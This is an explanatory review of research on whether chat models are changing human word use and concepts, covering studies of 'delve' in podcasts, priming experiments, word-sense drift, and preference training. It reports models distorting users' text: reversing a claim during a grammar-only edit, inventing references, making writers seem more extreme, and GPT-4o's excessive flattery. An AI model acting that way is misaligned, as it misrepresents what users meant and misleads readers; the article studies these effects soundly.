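"Delve" is only one of 36 words from science and technology podcasts in the top 1% of GPT scores. In the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, use of 28 of them grew faster relative to their controls than before, and for 13 the change was too large to attribute to noise. On average, growth sped up by about 7% a year, while random sets of words would rarely have exceeded 3%. Leaving out "delve" barely changes the result. The words that ChatGPT most underuses didn't become rarer in speech, so podcasters seem to have added words without dropping others.

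### A smaller study of science podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, had already used a simpler design to look for AI-favoured words in unscripted speech. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the speakers weren't reading from a script.

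They searched for 34 AI-favoured words and found 20. Fourteen of the 20 had become more common and six less common. On a weighted average, their use rose by about 23%, while use of a comparison group of synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be due to chance. Five of the increases were statistically significant on their own: "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, and "strategically", "align" and "significant" rose less.

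"Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, close to the 44% rise that Yakura and colleagues later found in the same kind of podcast. But the increase wasn't statistically significant, because the word is rare even in a sample of 22 million words, with only about 30 uses before and 50 after.

Use of "crucial" fell by 25% in the smaller study, but it is among the words whose growth sped up in the larger one. Both results could be true because the studies measure different things. Anderson and colleagues compared average frequency in two periods several years apart, whereas Yakura and colleagues tested whether a word departed from its expected path in the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release. A word already in decline could pick up after the release and still be rarer than it was in 2019.

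The mix of podcasts is a weakness of the smaller study. It used equal numbers of episodes, but their lengths vary, so the word counts are unequal. Lex Fridman's long interviews supply about a fifth of the words from before 2022 and nearly a third of those from after it, so part of any change could come from the larger share of words spoken by him and his guests.

Anderson and colleagues do not reach a conclusion about the cause. As in written news, many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The researchers compare them to "touch base" and "awesome", which spread in the 2000s without AI.

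### Existing trends and changes of topic

The larger study can better test whether the words would have spread anyway, because a synthetic control matches a word's earlier trend as well as its frequency. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in other months. They tried 28 dates early enough for the 18-month follow-up to end before the real release, and none produced as large an average change in the AI-favoured words as the real date. A slow rise that began years earlier wouldn't produce that pattern, so something changed around the end of 2022.

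Some words may have become more or less common in speech because people were talking about different topics. Anderson and colleagues suspect that "align" rose partly because people had started to talk about aligning AI with human values. When Yakura and colleagues looked for the words whose use had changed most clearly, regardless of their GPT scores, the steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". The rises included "gpu", "python" and "vector", which are words used in machine learning. These changes could all have happened without anyone imitating a chatbot. But a change of topic can't easily explain the rise of "boast" and "meticulous", because they don't belong to any particular topic.

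One version of the topic explanation fits "delve". Some podcasters may have said the word only because they were discussing how often ChatGPT uses it. In the spring of 2024, within the period when "delve" was 44% above its control, researchers and journalists were pointing it out as a sign of ChatGPT use. Such discussion could inflate the figure for "delve", but it would hardly affect the figures for two dozen less famous words.

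### Why speakers may have dropped "delve"

In written text, "delve" could have declined because authors avoided it or because newer models stopped producing it. Kosch and colleagues found that 11 of 17 AI-favoured words had more than doubled in frequency in papers from their computing conference by 2024, but seven of those 11 had fallen below their earlier level by 2026. They attribute the decline to changes in the models, arguing that the words fell unevenly although all of them were publicly known as signs of AI. Yakura and colleagues found such a change when they had models edit abstracts. GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380 and GPT-4o by 40, while GPT-5 made the word slightly rarer than in the originals.

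A new model can immediately change the text people paste from it, but it can affect their speech only by making them less likely to come across a word. If reduced exposure were the only cause, the use of "delve" in speech should have drifted back to its earlier level and stopped there. A fall below that level would suggest that people had begun to avoid the word. Yakura and colleagues offer this explanation, noting that "delve" dropped sharply once the media had discussed it and that listeners infer what group a speaker belongs to from word choices. A speaker who says "delve" now risks sounding like a chatbot, or like someone who relies on one.

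The figures for all categories give some support to this. In them, "delve" never clearly rose but still ended up 35% below its control, which fits avoidance because people can avoid a word they never took up. The margin of error is wide, so avoidance is a likely but not established cause of the fall. Publicity also can't fully explain it, because Scientific American named "meticulous" alongside "delve", and the use of "meticulous" has remained elevated.

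### An experiment with cups and mugs

Podcast data can't show that any particular person picked up a word from a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues tested this directly in April 2026, in a preregistered experiment with 496 people recruited online.

The participants played a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, they saw six pictures, typed questions to work out which one the chatbot was looking at, and then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", "fix" and "repair", or "cracked" and "fractured". They chose the word from each pair at random for each participant. Each word came up in four rounds.

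The participants then spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles, to take their minds off the game. Afterwards, they described three new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. Because each person had been randomly assigned one of the two words to read, neither an existing trend nor a change of topic can explain the gap.

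Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 (3%) had spotted the pattern, and most of them attributed it to regional or stylistic differences. In a final task, participants saw both words side by side and chose the one they would prefer to use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. In the spoken descriptions, when people used either word, they had used the chatbot's about 72% of the time, so the effect seems to have been weaker when they could see both options.

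This is good evidence that a chat model can change which word people choose, usually without their noticing. It doesn't show that the change lasts, because each person took part in only one session and the spoken test came minutes after the game. The effect might fade by the next morning or grow over months of daily use.

The words were also easy to change. The researchers chose familiar synonyms that did not differ strongly in formality, so people had little reason to resist saying "mug" instead of "cup". "Delve" is more formal than "look into", and people now associate it with chatbots. They have even more reason to resist changing contested words. Someone with a firm view of a protest won't necessarily start calling the crowd "rioters" because a chatbot does.

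### Who adapts to whom in real conversations

The chatbot in the experiment had instructions not to repeat a participant's word when it was the wrong one of a pair, so a person who typed "cup" would always get "mug" in reply. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined tens of thousands of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that ordinary chat models behave quite differently.

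People tend to adopt the wording of whoever they are talking to. Blevins measured this by taking the probability that a reply contains a word when the previous message contained it, and subtracting the probability that any reply contains it. A score of 0.1 means a word is 10 percentage points more likely to appear in a reply when the previous message used it. For common English nouns, most of which have synonyms, the average score was 0.14 for ChatGPT's users, compared with 0.13 and 0.10 in two collections of conversations between people. Users therefore adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

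ChatGPT's score was 0.44, three times that of its users. It adapted more than its users did in all eight languages, both in nouns and in small grammatical words such as pronouns and prepositions. Some of this repetition must come from staying on the subject, since a question about a car usually gets an answer about a car, but this is also true of human replies.

Within a single conversation, then, ChatGPT follows a user's wording more than it steers it. A user who writes "sofa" will probably read "sofa" in the reply. A model can influence people most through words it introduces itself, such as "crucial" in an answer to a question that didn't contain it. In the guessing game, the model didn't follow people's wording as it usually does, so the game may overstate how often people see a chatbot's preferred synonym in place of their own.

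Blevins used conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may adapt more or less than those did. The comparison with human conversation covers only English, as do both podcast studies. In other languages, the evidence of changing habits comes from typed chats and from written news, as in Juzek's study, and a model may have written some of that text.

### How one source can influence a whole population

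Most speakers influence few people, who influence them in return. A chat model talks to millions of people, but what any one of them says hardly affects how it uses language. Yakura and colleagues used a simulation to explore what difference this imbalance makes.

A computer simulation had 2,000 imaginary speakers, each in contact with about six others, who chose between two synonyms. At the start, about 10% preferred the first synonym. At each step, the program picked a random speaker, who usually copied the current preference of a random contact. Once in 200 steps, the speaker instead chose afresh, with a 10% chance of picking the first synonym. This kept the population from settling permanently on one word.

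After 100 rounds, the researchers added a "hub", a source that always used the first synonym. Depending on the run, the hub was in contact with 10 to 200 speakers (0.5% to 10% of the population). For comparison, they ran the simulation with a speaker who also always used the first synonym but had only the usual six contacts. The hub increased the use of the word far more than this speaker did. The word also spread to speakers who had no contact with the hub, because they copied people who did.

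If real speech works at all like this, people who never use a chat model can still pick up its vocabulary from friends, colleagues and podcasts. But the result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. Someone in contact with the hub copies it about one time in seven, which assumes that a chatbot has as much influence as a friend. The simulated people also can't dislike a word because of its origin, so the simulation couldn't reproduce the decline of "delve".

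The hub also has its effect only because its word choice never changes. A language model that a developer regularly updated to match how people talk would be more like an ordinary speaker with very many contacts, who copies others and is copied by them. It could still spread a word by accident if its updates lagged behind how people talk. A model built to steer usage would be much closer to the hub.

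## Evidence that meanings are changing too

"Delve" and similar words have become more common, but that does not show that chat models are changing concepts. Most of the relevant research addresses related questions: whether word senses have shifted, whether a model alters the claims in a text it edits, and whether it changes the writer's opinions.

### Words whose senses have shifted

A word's typical meaning can change without the word gaining a new sense, because writers use one of its existing senses more and another less. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) looked for this kind of change in 37,760 papers on natural language processing, comparing papers from 2020 to 2022 with papers from July 2023 to the end of 2024.

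Their methods rely on the fact that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. For each period, they trained a program that gives every word a vector, here a list of 100 numbers, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. For each word w, they found the 100 words with the closest vectors, n₁ to n₁₀₀, and averaged their similarity to w:

D(w) = [cos(w, n₁) + cos(w, n₂) + … + cos(w, n₁₀₀)] / 100

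The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A word used in a narrow range of contexts tends to have close neighbours, so a rise in D suggests that the word has become more specialised, and a fall suggests that it has become more general.

To tell senses apart, Miletić and Falk collected up to 1,000 sentences per period for each word. A language model gave the word a separate vector in each sentence, so that "bank" next to "river" would differ from "bank" next to "loan". An algorithm then grouped nearby vectors into eight clusters, without a list of senses to work from. The researchers read sentences from the clusters, named the sense they saw, and counted how many sentences came from each period.

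The table shows the percentage of each cluster's sentences that came from the later papers. About 50% would mean no change.

| Word | Older sense | Newer sense | Change in D | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "utilize" | use to the fullest potential (40%) | make use of (56%) | −0.026 | More general |
| "crucial" | decisive for an outcome (42%) | important (62%) | −0.018 | More general |
| "ensure" | make sure, in many contexts (35%) | guarantee (57%) | +0.013 | More specialised |
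| "notably" | especially (37%) | very (56%) | +0.029 | More specialised |

In the older cluster for "utilize", a system might utilize people's interests to improve its recommendations. In the newer one, researchers "utilize" a standard piece of software, and the word just means "use". "Ensure", by contrast, narrowed towards phrases about guaranteeing the quality of data or the fairness of an experiment. The result for "crucial" suggests it has lost some of its force.

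These shifts are modest, and some may be changes in grammar more than in meaning. In the four sentences that Miletić and Falk print from the older cluster for "ensure", the word is always followed by "that" ("ensure that the model focuses"), while in the four from the newer cluster it is always followed by a noun phrase ("ensure the quality of data"). "Guarantee" could replace "ensure" in both. The older examples of "crucial" put it before a noun ("crucial factors"), while the newer ones say that it is crucial to do something. "Notably" is the most convincing case of a change in meaning, because "notably, the model fails" and "notably lower" clearly use the word in different senses.

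The evidence that chat models caused the shifts is also indirect. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, the rate of "utilize" rose from 257 to 1,906 uses per million words. That links the word's growing popularity to AI, but they measured senses only in the published papers, not in the rewritten passages. They also did not compare two periods from before ChatGPT, which would have shown how much senses normally shift in a few years. And since authors paste in text from the model, the newer senses may reflect the model's usage and not yet their own. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) warns that a model can add words to a paper for reasons unrelated to the science, and that anyone tracking the vocabulary may then wrongly conclude that scientists have changed how they think.

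### Claims that change in the rewriting

A model can also change what a text says while every word in it keeps its usual meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each. In one test, they asked the models to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of the cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version dropped "perhaps" and said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the student's conclusion.

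These examples show that a request for light editing can alter a claim, but not how often this happens. The study's main measure is the distance between vectors for the whole essay before and after editing. By that measure, the models changed the essays much more than the students did when revising their own drafts, and nearly always in the same direction. But a large distance could come from a reversed argument or from a more formal style. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which would move an essay's vector a long way without changing its conclusion.

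The loss of "perhaps" fits a wider pattern, since *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* also reports that GPT reduces hedging when it revises scientific writing. Models sometimes add content as well. *CLEAR* (2025) manually checked arguments that Meta's Llama 3.1 had "improved" and found invented references in texts that had originally cited real sources.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of how a writer's stance changes. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version based on the person's own paragraph, bullet points, or only a rating of how much they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time.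 They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had played any part. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Distortion was greatest when the model had only a rating to work from, averaging 10.5 points over 20 scales, including ones for clarity and emotion. It still averaged 6.0 points when the model had to "improve" an existing paragraph.

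Most writers said they did not want AI to make them sound more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so did not change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues also told the model to preserve the writer's stance, which made no reliable difference. Generating several versions and using a scoring model to pick the one closest to the writer's position worked better. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A developer who wants a model to preserve what users mean may therefore have to offer a less popular product.

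Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite effect in an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had a model write much of the essay than among people without access to one. Both results could be true if a model exaggerates a position that the user gives it and writes a more neutral essay when the user gives it none. Their finding is weaker evidence, though. They assigned access to the model at random, but the 55 people with access chose how heavily to rely on it, and those with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

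### Assistants that lean to one side

If a model makes a person's text more one-sided, the person may come to believe the view in it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this before most people had used a chat model. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either for or against social media.

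In any given sentence, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. On a numerical scale the difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain the effect on the posts, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistants still affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing.

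In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions influence writers, using logs from 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their own sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of searching their memories for one of their own. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the essays even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could edit the result.

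*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The study had 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so the arguments alone can't account for the shift.

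In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before assigning them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had an assistant again moved towards its side, while those of the unaided group did not change. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

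These experiments are good evidence that a model can shift people's opinions, at least briefly, without their noticing. They don't show how much ordinary chat models do this, because the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. The researchers also didn't test whether the shift lasted for weeks.

Changing an opinion is also different from changing a concept. Someone who turns against the death penalty still counts the same punishments as death penalties. Researchers can compare answers from before and after only if the question means the same thing both times, and they could mistake one kind of change for the other. On a five-point scale, a person may stop agreeing that "the protest was non-violent" either because they learned something new about the protest or because they started to count broken windows as violence, and their answer would move the same way in both cases.

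### Srivastava's argument about words without speakers

Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that the threat to meaning is more fundamental than changes in particular words. The argument starts from the theory of speech acts developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. In this theory, people use language to do things such as promise, ask or apologise, and an utterance succeeds as a promise partly because listeners recognise the speaker's intention to make one. Until recently, readers could assume that a person had meant a text and would answer for it. Now a judge who reads a moving letter of remorse cannot be sure that anyone felt it. If a model wrote the letter, it is unclear whether the user, the developer or the people who wrote the training data should answer for it.

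Srivastava adds a second argument, about drift. Models learn from text that increasingly includes the output of earlier models. If α is the share of model-written text, the next model learns from the mixture

P_mix = (1 − α)P_human + αP_model

where each P gives the probabilities of different utterances. Models under-represent rare expressions, so each round of training would make these rarer still, "like a photocopy of a photocopy". Srivastava expects unusual forms and minority perspectives to go first and fine distinctions of meaning to follow. To illustrate this, he repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output. With each round, its word frequencies moved further from those of the original human text.

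The experiment is weak support for a claim about meaning because it measures only word frequencies. GPT-2 was also trained only on its own samples, which is equivalent to setting α at 1. The real value of α is unknown, but the Pew Research Center's detector flagged only about a tenth of English web pages in mid-2026. In scientific writing, Bekkerman and colleagues found that only a small part of the vocabulary had changed. The data on word senses don't show a widespread loss of distinctions either. "Crucial" and "utilize" became vaguer, as Srivastava would predict, but "ensure" and "notably" became more specialised. Across the words whose frequency changed, Miletić and Falk found only a weak tendency for those used more often to become more general (a correlation of −0.26 between growth in use and change in D).

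The argument about intentions holds up better, though it applies to some texts much more than others. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues did endorse the AI versions. When they preferred one to their own paragraph, just over half said that it expressed their opinion better. Their intentions still controlled the text, but only loosely, since they accepted a more extreme stance than the one they had expressed themselves. Peer review comes closer to what Srivastava fears. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, each with one review that a detector classed as human and one it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. An editor who reads "this is a strong paper" in such a review understands the words, but may be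 wrong to think that an expert reached that judgement.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kind. They reject a reply based on semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as how experts in the community use it. According to that reply, a model's words could get their meaning from how the community uses them. The dispute doesn't settle whether people's concepts are changing, because readers interpret a model's sentences as ordinary English and can pick up a new way of applying "violent" from them whether or not the model meant anything.

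### What would show a changed concept

The most direct test would be to see whether people sort new cases differently after exposure to a model. Researchers could first ask people which of several events were violent, such as a scuffle, a smashed window and a blocked road. For the next few weeks, the participants would get their news summaries from a chat model. For half of them, the model would apply "violent" to property damage, and for the other half, only to harm to people. Unlike experiments that openly teach people a revised concept, this one would never have the model explain or defend its usage.

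Everyone would then sort new events without the model's help, because someone who repeats a label from a summary may only be remembering it. The researchers would also ask participants what happened in each event and how bad it was. If the two groups agreed on those questions but called different events "violent", the model would have changed their concept of violence. A second round some months later would show whether the change lasted. The experiment with cups and mugs doesn't test for a change in concept, because either word fitted the picture.

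Several experiments contain parts of such a test. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased after they worked with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue in a simulated medical task with advice from a biased system, and they kept making its errors when they later worked alone.

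Unlike opinion surveys, both experiments measured how people sort cases. But neither used a chat model, and both tasks had correct answers, so participants had a reason to trust a machine that seemed competent. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* did use text from a chat model. Participants chose personality traits for male and female characters, and their choices became more or less stereotypical depending on which version of GPT-3.5's descriptions they read. This is a change in what people expect of men and women, which could happen without a change in what they mean by a trait word such as "gentle". The study also doesn't show what would happen with a contested word like "violent", where there are no agreed correct answers.

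## Tests on the models themselves

The later stages of a chat model's training change its vocabulary a great deal, even though the first stage teaches it to predict what people write, which might lead it to follow existing usage by default. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' vocabulary with human text, and by comparing the same model before and after the later stages.

### Where "delve" came from

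In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024 across 26.7 million PubMed abstracts. They worked down from the steepest rise, skipping words such as "omicron" whose popularity had an obvious explanation, until they had 50. They then gave GPT-3.5 short summaries of 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had it write new versions. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in the model's versions than in the originals. This comparison removed words like "mash", which had become ten times as common although people don't generally associate it with ChatGPT.

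If the model had simply copied its training data, the 21 words should be common in that data. OpenAI doesn't publish it, so Juzek and Ward checked three likely sources: arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a large collection of mostly news text. The words were far rarer in all three than in the model's abstracts.

They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. In samples of English from around the world, the 21 words didn't stand out in any national variety. But most of these samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" was so rare before ChatGPT that samples that small could easily miss a real difference between countries.

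To test whether a model's architecture was responsible, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the same architecture. One had only the first stage of training, and Meta had trained the other further for conversation. They gave both versions the human and ChatGPT abstracts and measured the average entropy per word. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts most of it on a few.

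| Abstracts | Llama 2 before further training | Llama 2 after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The first version had about the same entropy on both kinds of text. The second had clearly lower entropy on ChatGPT's abstracts, which suggests that further training had moved it towards that style. Architecture can't explain the difference. The test doesn't isolate the 21 words, though, since ChatGPT's prose differs from human prose in many other ways.

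Juzek and Ward suspected that the model's use of the 21 words came from preference training, so they asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts about the same research. ChatGPT had written both, one with instructions to use some of the words and the other with instructions to avoid them. If the model had learned the words from raters' preferences, participants should have favoured the abstracts written to use them. In the 607 usable ratings, they slightly favoured the abstracts written to avoid them, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.174).

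When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, people chose the abstract without the AI-favoured words about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with the words about 52% of the time, which is well within the range of chance. Some participants had probably learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. The design also put the words at a disadvantage, because forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse. Juzek and Ward judged the experiment inconclusive.

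### The same model before and after preference training

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a newer model and a better way of making the pairs. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, only one of which Meta had put through preference training, and asked for continuations. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3.

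The trained version used 814 words significantly more often. All but one were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts, so training had moved the model away from human usage on these words. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI. A few words made the list by accident, such as "radar", which appears because several abstracts were about radar and only the trained version stayed on that subject.

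Meta had also trained that version to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary, but the comparison can't separate it from the rest. They therefore tested whether people do prefer text with these words. They gave each word a score based on its rate per million words in the two versions:

score = (rate after − rate before) / rate before × 100 / 1000

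"Nuanced" scores 8.3, while "of", which rose by only 2%, scores 0.002. An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. For each of 50 papers, the trained model wrote 500 abstracts from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward threw out any that contained the 21 words from their first study, then chose 30 pairs of similar length whose scores differed most. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. The model chose its own words this time, so none had to be forced into a sentence.

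AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from such countries, nine-tenths of them in Africa. They excluded 187 for careless or incomplete work. The rest chose the high-scoring abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. The main test (p < 0.01) treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 0.524, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The reported z-score of 33.2 measures the estimate's distance from zero, not from 0.5. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that could be chance by the usual standards.

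Suppose the preference is real. Training can amplify a slight preference considerably. Meta used a method called direct preference optimisation for Llama 3. In the idealised theory behind it, if raters choose answer A over answer B with probability q, training multiplies the odds of A against B by

[q / (1 − q)]^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. With q at 0.524 and β at 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is about 2.6. So raters who barely favour an answer can make it more than twice as likely relative to its rival. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Either Meta's raters had much stronger preferences than the people in this experiment, or something else in the training contributed.

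In pairs where the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Training had promoted "nuanced" more than any other word, yet it may have put raters off. By 2025 some people had perhaps come to recognise it as a sign of AI, as with "delve". Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards, however, and call for more data.

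The tests also don't show why raters would favour such words. Raters tend to be young, and most AI-favoured words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary early. Alternatively, raters who have to judge unfamiliar text quickly may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Under the first explanation, the model follows a particular group's usage, but under the second it follows nobody's, because a rater who rewards "underscore" while skimming may never say or write it.

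### Habits that start elsewhere in training

*The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests that preference training isn't the only reason models choose the same words. It compares 105 models' one-word answers to 96 prompts and finds that they often agree. To see when the agreement starts, the researchers tested several open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Before any training as assistants, these models ranked the most popular answer first for 56% to 68% of the prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training on sample answers didn't raise that share, though it made the popular answer more probable in the largest model.

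In another test, the models had to pick any word. The largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, never answered "serendipity" before its assistant training (0 of 199 attempts), but began to after training on sample answers. Preference training then suppressed the habit, cutting it to 7%, and further reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. It is unclear why the sample answers introduced it, since the word is rare in OLMo's later training data and two smaller models with similar training never produced it.

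A model trained as usual, with nobody making decisions about individual words, would therefore not simply reflect existing usage. Its usage depends partly on choices about sample answers, raters and settings such as β. That doesn't mean anyone chose "nuanced" or "serendipity", since raters judge whole answers and the manager who hired them may never have thought about vocabulary.

### How well developers can correct a habit

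OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to the reward for a playful personality, but the habit proved hard to remove. During training, goblin mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality as in answers with it. When OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, goblins and gremlins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered users the personality in GPT-5.5. Staff then found many mentions of the creatures in the sample answers used to train GPT-5.5.

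Withdrawing the personality had removed one source of goblins but left the other. OpenAI's account explains the cause convincingly, but it gives no counts for models trained after the company fixed the rewards and the training data, or for how well the instruction in Codex worked.

Filtering also requires someone to decide which uses count as a habit. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that would help, the share of answers that contain a word and the share that contain it where a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. A ban on the word lowers both shares. A good correction would lower the second but leave useful mentions alone, so that a child who asks for a story about a goblin still gets one.

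*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts Anthropic published for the two models. The prompt for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, contained an instruction to avoid "genuinely" and two similar words. The prompt for Opus 4.7, released in April, omitted it. Willison guessed that the new model no longer overused the words.

If so, the improvement didn't carry over to every model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the same month, and *Section 7*, an online summary of part of the company's report on that model, lists "genuinely" among the model's verbal habits. The line returned in September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and by November was also back in the prompt for an Opus model. Anthropic hasn't published counts of the word for these models, so outsiders can't tell whether training fixed the habit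 and a later model relearned it, or it never went away.

A correction in a system prompt also reaches only some readers. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that updates to these prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the version other businesses build into their products. A customer service chatbot running on Claude could keep saying "genuinely" after the Claude app had stopped.

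Companies often use prompts this way as a stopgap. *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) describes an instruction in Claude Sonnet 4's prompt never to open by calling a question good, great or fascinating. The article links the instruction to an OpenAI update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering about a month earlier, which left Anthropic too little time to retrain its own model. It argues that developers patch a new model's faults in the prompt and then try to train them out of the next one.

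OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Wu and colleagues report that the company's standard tests and its data on users' preferences had both missed the problem, so preference scores may not reveal an unwelcome habit.

Flattery is one of the few habits for which a developer has published comparable scores for successive models. Anthropic's automated audits tested each model about 4,000 times, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor 1.77. Those scores cover praise, agreement and apology as a whole, so they don't show whether particular phrases became rarer. For stock vocabulary, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models. They found mostly selected examples and statements of intent, including notes from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 about reducing jargon.

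Developers can evidently make a model use a word less, at least in one product. The published evidence doesn't show that they can do this permanently or without side effects, and it covers only words whose use nobody disputed. Getting a model to apply "violent" only to harm to people would be harder, because developers couldn't check the result by searching for a word.

### Contested words and the language of the question

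Nobody seems to have published an audit of how current models define contested words such as "violence", "terrorism" or "woman". The obvious method is to ask models what these words mean and check whether the definitions vary with the model, the language and the user. The available research tests related behaviour.

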